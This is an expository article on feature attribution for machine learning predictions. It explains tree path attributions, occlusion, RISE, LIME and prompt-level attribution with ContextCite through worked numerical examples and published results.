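# Perturbation-Based and Path-Based Feature Attribution for Machine Learning Predictions

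## What a feature attribution measures

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides one prediction of a machine learning model among the parts of its input. Suppose a model scores a patient's risk of some disease at 80, on a scale where the average patient scores 20. An attribution splits the difference of 60 among the patient's fever, cough and other inputs to the model. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to split it, and the results often differ, largely because the methods measure slightly different things.

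Feature attribution treats a model as a function f that takes an input x and returns a single number f(x). The number may be a predicted amount, such as how long an operation will last, or a score for a class, such as the "dog" score for a photograph. A classifier with a thousand classes produces a thousand scores, and an attribution covers one of them at a time. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines f as the raw score of the chosen class, before it is converted into a probability.

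The input x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) consists of n features, which are input variables such as a patient's age, a word, or a pixel. The attribution is a list of n numbers that gives each feature xᵢ a score φᵢ. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Single pixels mean little on their own, so with images people usually score regions, which are groups of pixels that they hide or keep together.

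A feature attribution explains one prediction, so it is usually called a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. For tree models, global explanations are much better established. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) lists three common global scores: the total reduction in training error from all the tests on a feature, the number of those tests, and the rise in the model's error when someone shuffles the feature's values across the test cases. A doctor can't learn anything about a particular patient from these scores. For example, in the mortality data examined in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), body mass index has a U-shaped relation to the risk of death, so it can have a high global score yet raise one person's predicted risk and lower another's.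 It is easier to get a global score from local attributions, by averaging the size of a feature's attributions over many cases.

An attribution also describes the model rather than the world. A cough can get a large share of the risk score even if curing it would not make the patient safer. Whether curing it would help is a causal question, and Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods can help answer it only under assumptions about where the data came from, and that users rarely state those assumptions.

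### How trees predict

A decision tree makes a prediction by putting an input through a series of tests, starting at the top node, called the root. Each node is either a split, which tests one feature and sends the input to one of two child nodes, or a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree in *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, sorts irises into three classes with two tests. It assigns irises with petals up to 0.80 cm wide to the first class, those with petals wider than that but no wider than 1.75 cm to the second, and the rest to the third.

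The training algorithm builds the tree from the root down. At each node it tries features and thresholds, keeps the split that makes outcomes most similar within each side, and repeats this on both sides. The prediction in a leaf comes from the training cases that end up there. For an amount, it is usually their mean outcome. For a class, it is the share of cases in that class, so a leaf with 18 sick patients and 2 healthy ones gives a 0.9 probability of sickness.

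The same averaging works at every node, not just at the leaves, which makes trees unusually convenient to explain. The node average is the mean of the model's output over all the training cases that pass through the node. The number of those cases is the node's cover. Lundberg and colleagues use a tiny tree that tests for fever first and cough second. It returns 80 for a patient with both symptoms and practically 0 for everybody else, and the four leaves hold equal numbers of training cases. With 100 cases in all, the nodes that matter look like this:

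| Node | Cover | Node average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root (all patients) | 100 | 20 |
| Fever: no | 50 | 0 |
| Fever: yes | 50 | 40 |
| Fever: yes, cough: no | 25 | 0 |
| Fever: yes, cough: yes | 25 | 80 |

The root average is the average of its two children weighted by cover, (50 × 0 + 50 × 40) / 100 = 20, so it depends on who was in the training data. If only 10 of the 100 patients had had both symptoms, the root average would be 8, even though the tree would still return the same prediction for every patient. The attributions in an explanation that starts from the root average would then add up to 72 points instead of 60.

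A single tree is seldom accurate enough to use alone, so practitioners combine many of them into a tree ensemble. In a random forest, each tree trains on a random resample of the data, and in many forests each split can use only a random subset of the features. The forest's output is the average of its trees. (In the original version the trees voted for a class; scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes the averaging of probabilities that the library uses instead.) A boosted ensemble grows its trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up the outputs of all K trees:

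f(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model and differ only in how they are trained. A forest averages its trees' outputs, which is the same as scaling each one down and summing them as a boosted model does. A feature's attributions in the individual trees can therefore be added or averaged in the same way.

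A boosted ensemble that sorts cases into two classes uses a sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to convert the sum s of its trees' outputs into a probability. A contribution of 1 to the sum raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the sum was 0 before, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if it was 3. Anyone who reads an attribution for such a model needs to know whether it measures a change in the sum or in the probability.

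Anybody can read the iris tree directly, but ensembles are much harder to read. One of the models in *Explainable AI for Trees*, which predicts the length of hospital procedures, has 530 trees with up to 10 levels of tests each, so a single prediction can involve 5,300 tests. Lundberg and colleagues reasonably call a bare report of the tests "unhelpful" for ensembles like this.

### Hiding the input or following it

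Perturbation methods explain a prediction by hiding part of the input and measuring how the output changes. For example, if covering the dog's head in a photograph lowers the model's score for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.3, the method attributes 0.6 of the score to the head. Most perturbation methods work on any model because they use only its outputs.

The other way is to follow the input through a tree and watch how the prediction builds up from the average. The patient with fever and cough starts at 20, the average over everybody. The fever test moves the average to 40 and the cough test moves it to 80. Each change goes to the feature that the node tests. This requires access to the inside of the tree, but nobody has to invent a version of the patient whose cough is "missing". ("Path" here means a route through a tree, although the word also names methods that integrate gradients along a line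 between two inputs.)

For a model that only adds up separate effects, the two procedures can be the same measurement run in opposite directions, but for the fever tree they give different scores. The path procedure gives 20 points to fever and 40 to cough, although the model treats the two symptoms identically. Hiding gives the two symptoms equal scores, but the size of those scores depends on how hiding is defined.

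### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found that 26 published methods all remove sets of features and measure the effect. A researcher specifies such a method completely by choosing how to remove the features, which output to study, and how to summarise the effects.

Removing a feature is difficult because most models need a value for every feature. An attribution method therefore usually replaces hidden features with a fill, such as zeros, grey, blur, or values from other cases. The choice of fill defines a new function F(x_S), the prediction when only the features in a set S are visible. This function should not depend on the original values of the hidden features. Tree models do not require a fill, because a method can instead follow both branches wherever the tree tests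 a hidden feature and average the results, weighted by cover.

If we hide the cough of the patient with both symptoms by replacing it with "no", the output falls from 80 to 0. If we hide it by averaging the two branches, the output falls from 80 to 40. The cough's attribution is therefore 80 or 40, depending on how we hide it, and both figures are correct.

The second choice is which output to study. Most of the 26 methods use the prediction itself. Others use the loss, which is the model's error against the true answer, and this can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose the patient with the score of 80 turns out to be healthy. The cough raised the prediction, which made it less accurate, so the cough's attribution is positive if the method explains the prediction and negative if it explains accuracy. Using the loss over a whole dataset makes the method global.

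That leaves the summary. A model with n features has 2ⁿ possible sets of visible features, which is already more than a million for n = 20, and no reader can take in a million numbers. Write u(S) for the chosen output when only the features in S are visible. The simplest summary hides each feature once and leaves the rest alone:

φᵢ = u(all features) − u(all features except i)

This takes only n + 1 runs of the model, but it ignores every case in which two or more features are missing together. More elaborate methods sample many sets of features at random, fit a simple surrogate model to the outputs, or compute Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be revealed. Some methods return only a set of the most influential features, without scores. Covert and colleagues treat such a set as a coarse attribution in which every feature gets a one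 or a zero.

Six of the 26 methods show how the choices combine. In the second row, a mask is a list of which regions are visible and which are hidden.

| Method | Removal | Output studied | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | change after hiding one region |
| RISE | zeros | prediction | mean output over random masks that keep the region |
| LIME (for images) | a default such as grey | prediction | coefficients of a linear surrogate |
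| Meaningful Perturbations | blur | prediction | a small region whose removal lowers the score |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | both branches, weighted by cover | prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | values from other cases | error over the dataset | change after removing one feature |

Occlusion and RISE differ only in the last column, so if their heatmaps for the same photograph disagree, the cause is the summary rather than the fill. *Explaining by Removing*, the extended version of the work by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), notes that the three choices are independent, so any removal can be combined with any output and any summary. It uses this to build and compare more than 60 new methods from parts of old ones. A study that compares two methods differing in all three choices can show that one did better, but not which choice made the difference.

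Crediting features along a tree's path is closely related to the 26 methods, though it is not one of them. Lundberg and colleagues describe it as revealing features one at a time, in the single order in which the tree happens to test them.

### Local accuracy

Many attribution methods aim at a property that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named local accuracy. The attributions, together with a starting value φ₀, must add up to the prediction:

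f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The starting value is the output when no feature is known. For a tree, it is the average at the root. Other methods use the model's output for a reference input, such as an all-black image, and the attribution explains the difference between that output and the output for the actual input.

The choice of reference can greatly affect the attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its reference value. Both sets of attributions satisfy local accuracy.

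In the fever tree, the path method is locally accurate (20 + 20 + 40 = 80), but hiding one symptom at a time is not. With the cover-weighted average, each symptom scores 40, for a total of 80 when there are only 60 points to explain. With "no" as the fill, each scores 80, for a total of 160. The two symptoms count only in combination, so hiding either one removes the same effect, and the method assigns the full effect to each. Each score correctly measures how far the output falls when that symptom is hidden, but the scores cannot be read as shares of a whole.

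Local accuracy alone is a weak requirement, because any split with the same total satisfies it. Fever and cough could receive 20 and 40, as the path assigns them, 30 and 30, which are the Shapley values under cover-weighted averaging, or even 100 and −40. Ruling out absurd splits requires a further condition such as consistency, under which a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to depend on that feature at least as much as before. Only experiments on the model can determine whether the remaining attributions are faithful, meaning that they match what the model does when its input changes.

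## Occlusion of one region at a time

Occlusion covers one region of an input, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Repeating this across a photograph produces a heatmap of the regions the prediction depends on. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) calls occlusion by its other common name, leave-one-out, and treats it as the simplest removal method.

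To make a map, a user chooses the size of the patch that covers the image, the fill (often plain grey), and the stride, which is the number of pixels the patch moves between one position and the next. In the procedure that Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe, the patch moves from left to right and top to bottom in fixed steps. At each position the user runs the model and records

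score = f(x) − f(x with the region covered)

If covering some lawn raises the output for "dog" from 0.90 to 0.92, the lawn scores −0.02, so it counted slightly against "dog". The last step is to colour each position by its score. When the stride is smaller than the patch, neighbouring patches overlap, so a pixel lies under several of them. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, gave each pixel the average score of all the patches that covered it.

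Occlusion runs the model once for each position of the patch, plus once for the uncovered image. On a square image 224 pixels wide, a 32 × 32 patch that moves 16 pixels at a time has (224 − 32) / 16 + 1 = 13 positions across and 13 down, or 13 × 13 = 169 in total. A stride of 8 gives 25 × 25 = 625 positions, nearly four times as many. The smaller stride samples the image more closely but doesn't show finer detail, because each score still measures the effect of covering 1,024 pixels, about 2% of the image. Finer detail requires a smaller patch, and the stride can be no larger than the patch without leaving gaps. Covering every pixel separately would take 50,176 runs.

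In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) used the 32-pixel patch with a stride of 16 and produced 2.4 maps a second for VGG-16, a standard image network. A method that makes a single backward pass through the network's layers produced 204 a second. Zintgraf and colleagues moved a 10-pixel patch one pixel at a time and tried ten different fills at each position. This requires more than 460,000 runs for a 224-pixel image and took them 70 minutes with VGG. Samek and colleagues point out that occlusion has the advantage of working even on a commercial model that users can reach only through an online service.

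### The object or its surroundings

Occlusion maps for images go back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). The broader idea of removing one feature and seeing how the prediction changes is older. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko described a method for this in 2008, which Zintgraf and colleagues built on. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether an image classifier finds the object in a photograph or just uses the surroundings, since a network could label most boats correctly by responding to water.

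Their network had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from 1.3 million examples. They moved a grey square over test photographs and recorded, at each position, the probability of the correct class and which class was most probable. They also tracked the learned pattern detector in the network's fifth layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

One photograph shows a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a tennis ball. For most positions of the square, the network's top prediction was still "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still in view, the top prediction became "tennis ball". This mistake is understandable because the network has to give a single label and the ball is also in the picture.

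In a photograph of a car, the strongest detector responded to the text on the car, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of several people and a dog, the strongest detector responded to the faces, but covering the dog lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct answer the most. Zeiler and Fergus attribute these mismatches to the classifier using many detectors at once. The strongest response inside a network therefore doesn't reliably show what the answer depends on, whereas occlusion tests this directly.

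Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network is "not just using broad scene context". They showed these maps for only three images and did not report how often the same result occurs across the test set. Other networks and photographs may well give different results. Zintgraf and colleagues compared three networks on a picture of a balloon. AlexNet, from which Zeiler and Fergus had adapted their network, seemed to rely more on the sky than the others did, while VGG depended heavily on the balloon's basket.

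"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also reports a small experiment that covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how much the resulting change in the network's fifth layer differed between dogs. The average difference was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and the nose, compared with 0.107 for random places. The network apparently processes the eyes of different dogs in similar ways, although it was never given labels for eyes. The gap had almost disappeared by the seventh layer.

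### Patch size and choice of output

The same photograph and network can give quite different maps depending on the patch size. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered an image with grey patches of several sizes, and only the bigger patches produced a map that focused on the main subject. The effects of separate pixels do not simply add up in a neural network. If a small patch hides part of a dog's ear, the network may still recognise the dog from the rest of the ear, whereas a large patch hides the whole ear.

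Zintgraf and colleagues expected single-pixel patches to have no effect, but these changed the prediction measurably. The signs of the scores were hard to interpret at that scale, and very large patches gave a blurred map, so they settled on a width of 10 pixels. They also note that the maps for large patches are not just averages of the maps for small ones.

I don't think any of these patch sizes is the correct one. A map made with 32-pixel patches shows how hiding patches of that size changes the prediction, so a user who wants to know about a dog's whole head should cover the whole head. The fill also matters, since a grey square can add new edges and colours to the image.

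The map also depends on which output f stands for. Most classifiers compute a raw score s for each class and then convert the K scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

The probability of a class can fall because its own raw score fell or because another class's raw score rose. Suppose a model gives a photograph a raw score of 5 for "African elephant" and 4 for "Indian elephant", and all other classes have negligible probability. The probability of "African elephant" is then 0.73. If covering the trunk lowers both raw scores by 2, the trunk gets an attribution of 2 on the raw score but 0 on the probability. If covering the ears lowers only the raw score for "African elephant" by 2, the ears also get 2 on the raw score, but they get 0.46 on the probability, which falls to 0.27.

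Zintgraf and colleagues found this pattern in a real photograph for which the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three raw-score maps looked alike, since all elephants share most of their features. The maps for the final probabilities differed, most importantly at the ears. Maps for the final probabilities can also contain puzzling negative scores. In a picture of a cockatoo, parts of the bird's body counted against "cockatoo", most likely because they were evidence for the network's second-ranked class, white wolf.

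Zintgraf and colleagues measured the change in log₂(p / (1 − p)) rather than in the probability p, because p barely changes when the network is very confident. On this scale, a fall in p from 0.999 to 0.990 is a drop of 3.3, while an equal fall from 0.500 to 0.491 is a drop of 0.05.

### Two small functions

The method is easier to judge on functions simple enough to check by hand. Let a and b equal 1 when regions A and B are visible and 0 when they are hidden. The function is max(a, b) if either region alone is enough for the full output, and min(a, b) if both are needed.

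| | Either suffices | Both needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with A and B visible | 1 | 1 |
| Output with A hidden | 1 | 0 |
| Output with B hidden | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both hidden | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion score of A | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion score of B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the scores | 0 | 2 |

Hiding everything lowers the output by 1 in both columns, so the regions' shares should add up to 1. When either region is enough on its own, hiding one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score 0. When both are needed, hiding either one lowers the output by 1, so the scores add up to 2, twice the total drop, as they did for fever and cough with "no" as the fill.

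In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) use the either-suffices function to object to leave-one-out in finance, where analysts divide a fund's return among the choices behind it. If either of two choices alone would have earned the full return, leave-one-out credits neither. They think the two should share the credit equally, as should two choices that work only in combination. Equal sharing is hard to dispute in both cases if the aim is to divide a bonus.

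They also describe the opposite procedure, which starts with every feature off and turns on one at a time. On the functions above, it gives both regions a score of 1 where either is enough, and 0 where both are needed. This procedure tests whether a region is enough by itself, while hiding a region tests whether it is necessary for the output when everything else is present.

Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) write in *Explainable Deep Learning* that occlusion cannot handle features whose joint presence matters, because it hides only one region at a time. I think this is a little too strong. When the model needs both regions, occlusion flags both but doesn't show that they work as a pair. The more serious failure occurs when either region is enough on its own. Hiding just one then leaves the prediction unchanged, so both regions score zero, the same as two regions the model ignores.

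Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show that even a very simple network can behave like the either-suffices function. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs and stays flat once the sum reaches 1, so when both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 has no effect. They call this saturation. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes how to construct such a case for image networks, by optimising two image patches until the output is the same with either patch as with both. Occlusion must score both patches at about zero because they are explicitly optimised to produce that result.

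Those cases are artificial, but saturation also seems to be common in ordinary use. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an experiment that gradually brightened photographs from black and tracked the output of Inception, a large image network. For most images the output levelled off early, at about a fifth of full brightness. The raw scores levelled off too, so using them instead of probabilities does not remove the problem. This is only indirect evidence about occlusion, because the experiment dimmed whole images rather than hiding parts of them.

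Redundancy in practice is often partial. *TempShap* (2026), a study of forecasting models, tested two equally noisy copies of one signal along with six irrelevant features. Leave-one-out assigned the two copies about half of their joint value. The result was probably above zero because two noisy readings are more informative than one. When the correlation between the two features was only 0.20, the shortfall disappeared.

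Occluding one region at a time can understate how much a network relies on the background. Suppose a network recognises cows partly by the grass around them. A grey square hides one piece of grass and leaves the rest, so every piece may score close to zero even if the grass as a whole matters a great deal. The maps made by Zeiler and Fergus are good evidence that their network's predictions depended on the object in those three photographs, but much weaker evidence that the background had no effect.

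Covering both regions in one extra run would reveal the redundancy. But 169 positions make 14,196 pairs, not counting larger groups, so methods that hide many regions together have to sample the combinations.

Ancona and colleagues prove that no set of scores with one number per feature can predict the effect of every removal unless the model is linear. In the either-suffices function, for example, hiding one region changes nothing, so both scores must be 0, but those scores wrongly imply that hiding both regions also changes nothing.

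They also measured how much this matters by hiding random sets of pixels or words and comparing the drop in output with the sum of the separate occlusion scores. The two are equal by definition for a single feature, and their correlation weakened as the sets grew. It stayed nearly perfect for a shallow network that classified film reviews, because each word contributed to that network's output almost independently of the others.

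An occlusion score is the amount by which a chosen model output falls when one region is replaced with a specific fill and everything else stays visible. A score of 0 means that the output did not fall when the region was replaced, but the region could still be sufficient by itself to produce that output. When the score equals the whole output, the other regions may also have contributed.

### Deleting words

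The same operation works on text, where the region is usually a word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, deleted one word at a time from sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose labels run from very negative to very positive. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, with positive scores for deletions that made the prediction worse. Deleting "greatest" scored 9.5 on average for the most accurate of their three networks and 0.7 for the least accurate, so the better model depended more on such words. Scores can be very large because the change is divided by the original log-likelihood, which is close to zero when the model is confident and right. Negative scores helped find mistakes. In a review that praises "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", deleting "bonehead"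 improved the prediction because the model had treated the word as an insult.

Li and colleagues also erased parts of the words' numerical representations. Their networks received each word as a list of 50 numbers, and with one widely used set of lists, a single position dominated the scores on almost every task. When they removed that position and retrained the networks, another position became dominant. Accuracy at identifying parts of speech was 91.2% before the removal and 91.5% after it. The high score was correct for the original network, but a retrained network could get the same information elsewhere.

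## Estimating importance from many random masks

Occlusion gives two redundant regions a score of 0 because it never hides both at once. Suppose a model's "cow" score is 1 if at least one of two patches of grass is visible and 0 otherwise, and each random mask hides each patch independently with probability 0.5. A quarter of the masks then hide both patches. The "cow" score averages 1 over the masks that keep a given patch and 0.5 over those that hide it, so each patch now has a measured effect of 0.5.

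An image divided into 49 regions has 2⁴⁹ possible masks, about 563 trillion, so RISE and LIME estimate their scores from a few thousand random ones.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score each pixel by the average output over the random masks that keep it:

S(pixel) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(pixel) = 1 ]

Here M is a random mask and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value, so hidden pixels turn black. A pixel that matters for the class tends to be visible when the output is high.

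Masking every pixel independently would work badly. A network's output can change a lot in response to tiny scattered changes in pixel values, and a larger set of possible masks also requires more samples. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore build each mask for a 224-pixel image from a coarse grid:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and keep each cell with probability ½.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 × 256 pixels, which leaves soft edges where pixels are dimmed instead of fully hidden.
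3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.

They run the model on N masked images and estimate the score as

S(pixel) ≈ (1 / (N × ½)) × Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(pixel)

If a mask dims a pixel to 0.3 of its brightness, 0.3 of the model's output for that image counts toward the pixel's sum. Covert and colleagues show that if the masks had no soft edges, the expected value of this sum would be exactly the mean output when the pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for the deeper ResNet-50.

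Their main experiment used the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The deletion score measures how quickly the class probability falls as pixels disappear in order of importance (lower is better), and the insertion score measures how quickly it rises as they return (higher is better). These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Model runs per image | Deletion | Insertion |
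| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel patch, stride 8 | 441 positions | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE also beat Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers and scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE came first on VGG16 as well. But it had eight times as many runs as LIME and 18 times as many as occlusion, so the table can't show how much of its lead comes from the scoring rule rather than the extra runs.

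A second test measured how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, RISE's did so 87.3% of the time with VGG16, compared with 80.0% for the best of four methods that use the network's internals. With ResNet-50, RISE came third at 88.9%, behind the best method's 90.6%. Petsiuk and colleagues put less weight on this test, reasonably, because if a network recognises cars by the road, a correct map would highlight the road and fail.

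The maps can still help find mistakes. ResNet-50 predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that black sheep were rare in the training data.

### LIME

LIME is two years older. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a surrogate to the model's behaviour near one input. For an image, the procedure is as follows:

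1. Divide the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Let zᵢ be 1 if super-pixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden.
2. Draw a mask by choosing at random how many super-pixels to keep, and then which ones.
3. Turn the hidden super-pixels grey (the choice of fill affects the result), run the model and record the output f(z).
4. Give the mask a weight π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the masked image and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
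5. After many masks, fit g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with at most K of the coefficients w₁ to w_d different from zero.

The coefficients are the attributions. Finding the best K super-pixels exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the selected super-pixels by ordinary least squares. For text, the regions are words and D is the cosine distance between documents. Using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of Inception took about 10 minutes.

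To test whether LIME finds the words a model relies on, Ribeiro and colleagues trained small classifiers on product reviews so that no prediction used more than 10 words. With 15,000 samples per review, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered, both for logistic regression and for decision trees. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. This is good evidence that random masks help with redundant features, although a model that uses ten words is much easier to explain than a large neural network.

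In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same ten with LIME's explanations.

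| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group, and some students might have noticed the snow by looking at the photographs again. The flaw was also very easy to see.

In another experiment, closer to a real decision, crowd workers chose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier with the higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) relied on quirks of the dataset such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always under "Atheism". On newly collected web pages, its accuracy was only 57.3%, against 69.0% for the other. Workers who saw explanations from either LIME or the greedy method were good at picking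 the classifier that generalised better, but they did better with LIME.

### Three regions and eight masks

To see how the two scoring rules differ, suppose an image has three regions and the output is 1 if regions 1 and 2 are both visible, and 0 otherwise. Region 3 is irrelevant. All eight masks are equally likely, and two of them give an output of 1.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
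| Average output when kept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average output when hidden | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

RISE reports the first row, so the irrelevant region gets a positive score of 0.25. Every irrelevant region receives this score, which is the average output over all eight masks. The ranking is still correct, but 0 on a RISE map does not mean "no effect" unless the reader first subtracts the overall average.

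An unweighted linear fit to the eight outputs gives

g(z) = −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0z₃

Its coefficients equal the last row of the table, which gives the difference between the averages with and without each feature. When all subsets are equally likely, this difference is the Banzhaf value, as *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) defines it.

LIME's proximity weights change these numbers. If each hidden region divides a mask's weight by 9, the fit gives regions 1 and 2 a coefficient of 0.9 each. With steeper weights the coefficients approach 1, the value occlusion gives. The same weights lower the grass patches' coefficients from 0.5 towards 0, again the value occlusion gives. A narrow neighbourhood therefore brings back occlusion's failure to detect the grass patches' importance, which random masks were meant to fix. Sarpong and Commey count the distribution of perturbations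 among the choices that define what LIME, RISE and occlusion measure, so a study that uses LIME should state its σ.

### Sampling error

All eight masks can be run when there are three regions, but 49 regions have too many possible masks, so the scores are estimated from a random sample and vary from run to run. In the example above, 100 random masks would keep region 3 about 50 times. The standard error of its average output when kept is then √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06, and the standard error of the difference between kept and hidden is about 0.09. Region 3 is irrelevant, but it could score 0.15 in one run and −0.10 in the next. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 masks.

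RISE's formula adds some noise because it divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel rather than the actual number. If a model always outputs 0.9 and RISE uses 4,000 on-off masks, a pixel stays visible in 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so its score varies by about 0.014 around 0.9. The map would show faint blotches even though no pixel affects the output. Dividing by the actual count removes this error.

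Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE's deletion score on ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.0005 across three runs. The score is averaged over a whole dataset, so errors in individual maps largely cancel out. They also show maps with background noise, which they attribute partly to sampling.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because of the proximity weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, arguing that fitting a LIME explanation has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The limit of K features makes the noise more visible, because when two regions are nearly tied for the last place, which one appears in the explanation depends on chance. Running LIME again with different random masks can reveal this.

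### What a linear surrogate loses

More masks do not help with the other source of error, which is that the true function may not be linear. For the three regions, g predicts 0.75 when regions 1 and 2 are both visible, 0.25 when only one of them is, and −0.25 when neither is. The true outputs are 1, 0 and 0, so g is off by 0.25 on every mask. A common measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − average f)²

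It equals 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that always predicts the average. Here it is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67.

The lost third reflects how the two regions interact. If either region were sufficient instead of both being necessary, the fit would still give each a coefficient of 0.5, and only the constant w₀ would change, from −0.25 to 0.25. A reader who sees only the attributions therefore cannot tell whether the model needs both regions or only one of them.

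Adding a term for the product z₁z₂ makes the fit exact. But 100 regions have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and someone has to choose which to include. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user, who could at least see from a low R² that the fit is poor. They also point out that no combination of super-pixels can explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia photographs "retro", because no patch is responsible for the label.

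### Sentences in a prompt

The same methods now serve to find out which parts of a prompt led a language model to its answer. Deleting a passage may change the wording of the whole answer, which makes the outputs hard to compare. Researchers therefore usually hold the original answer fixed and measure how probable the model finds it when part of the prompt is missing. If the answer R consists of the tokens (words or word pieces) r₁ to r_T, the output is

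log p(R | prompt) = Σ log p(rₜ | prompt, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

A single run of the model gives all the terms without generating new text. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.05, the log-probability falls by 2.3.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies a procedure much like LIME to this output. It usually treats each sentence of the supplied documents as a region and deletes random subsets of these regions, with every subset equally likely and no proximity weights. It then uses Lasso to fit a sparse linear surrogate that predicts log(p / (1 − p)), which is almost the same as log p for long answers because their probability is tiny.

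ContextCite needs few runs. In one example, a model's answer about the weather in Antarctica was based on a text of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to fit an accurate surrogate. Lasso can estimate 98 coefficients from 32 runs if only a few of the coefficients matter, whereas ordinary regression cannot. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

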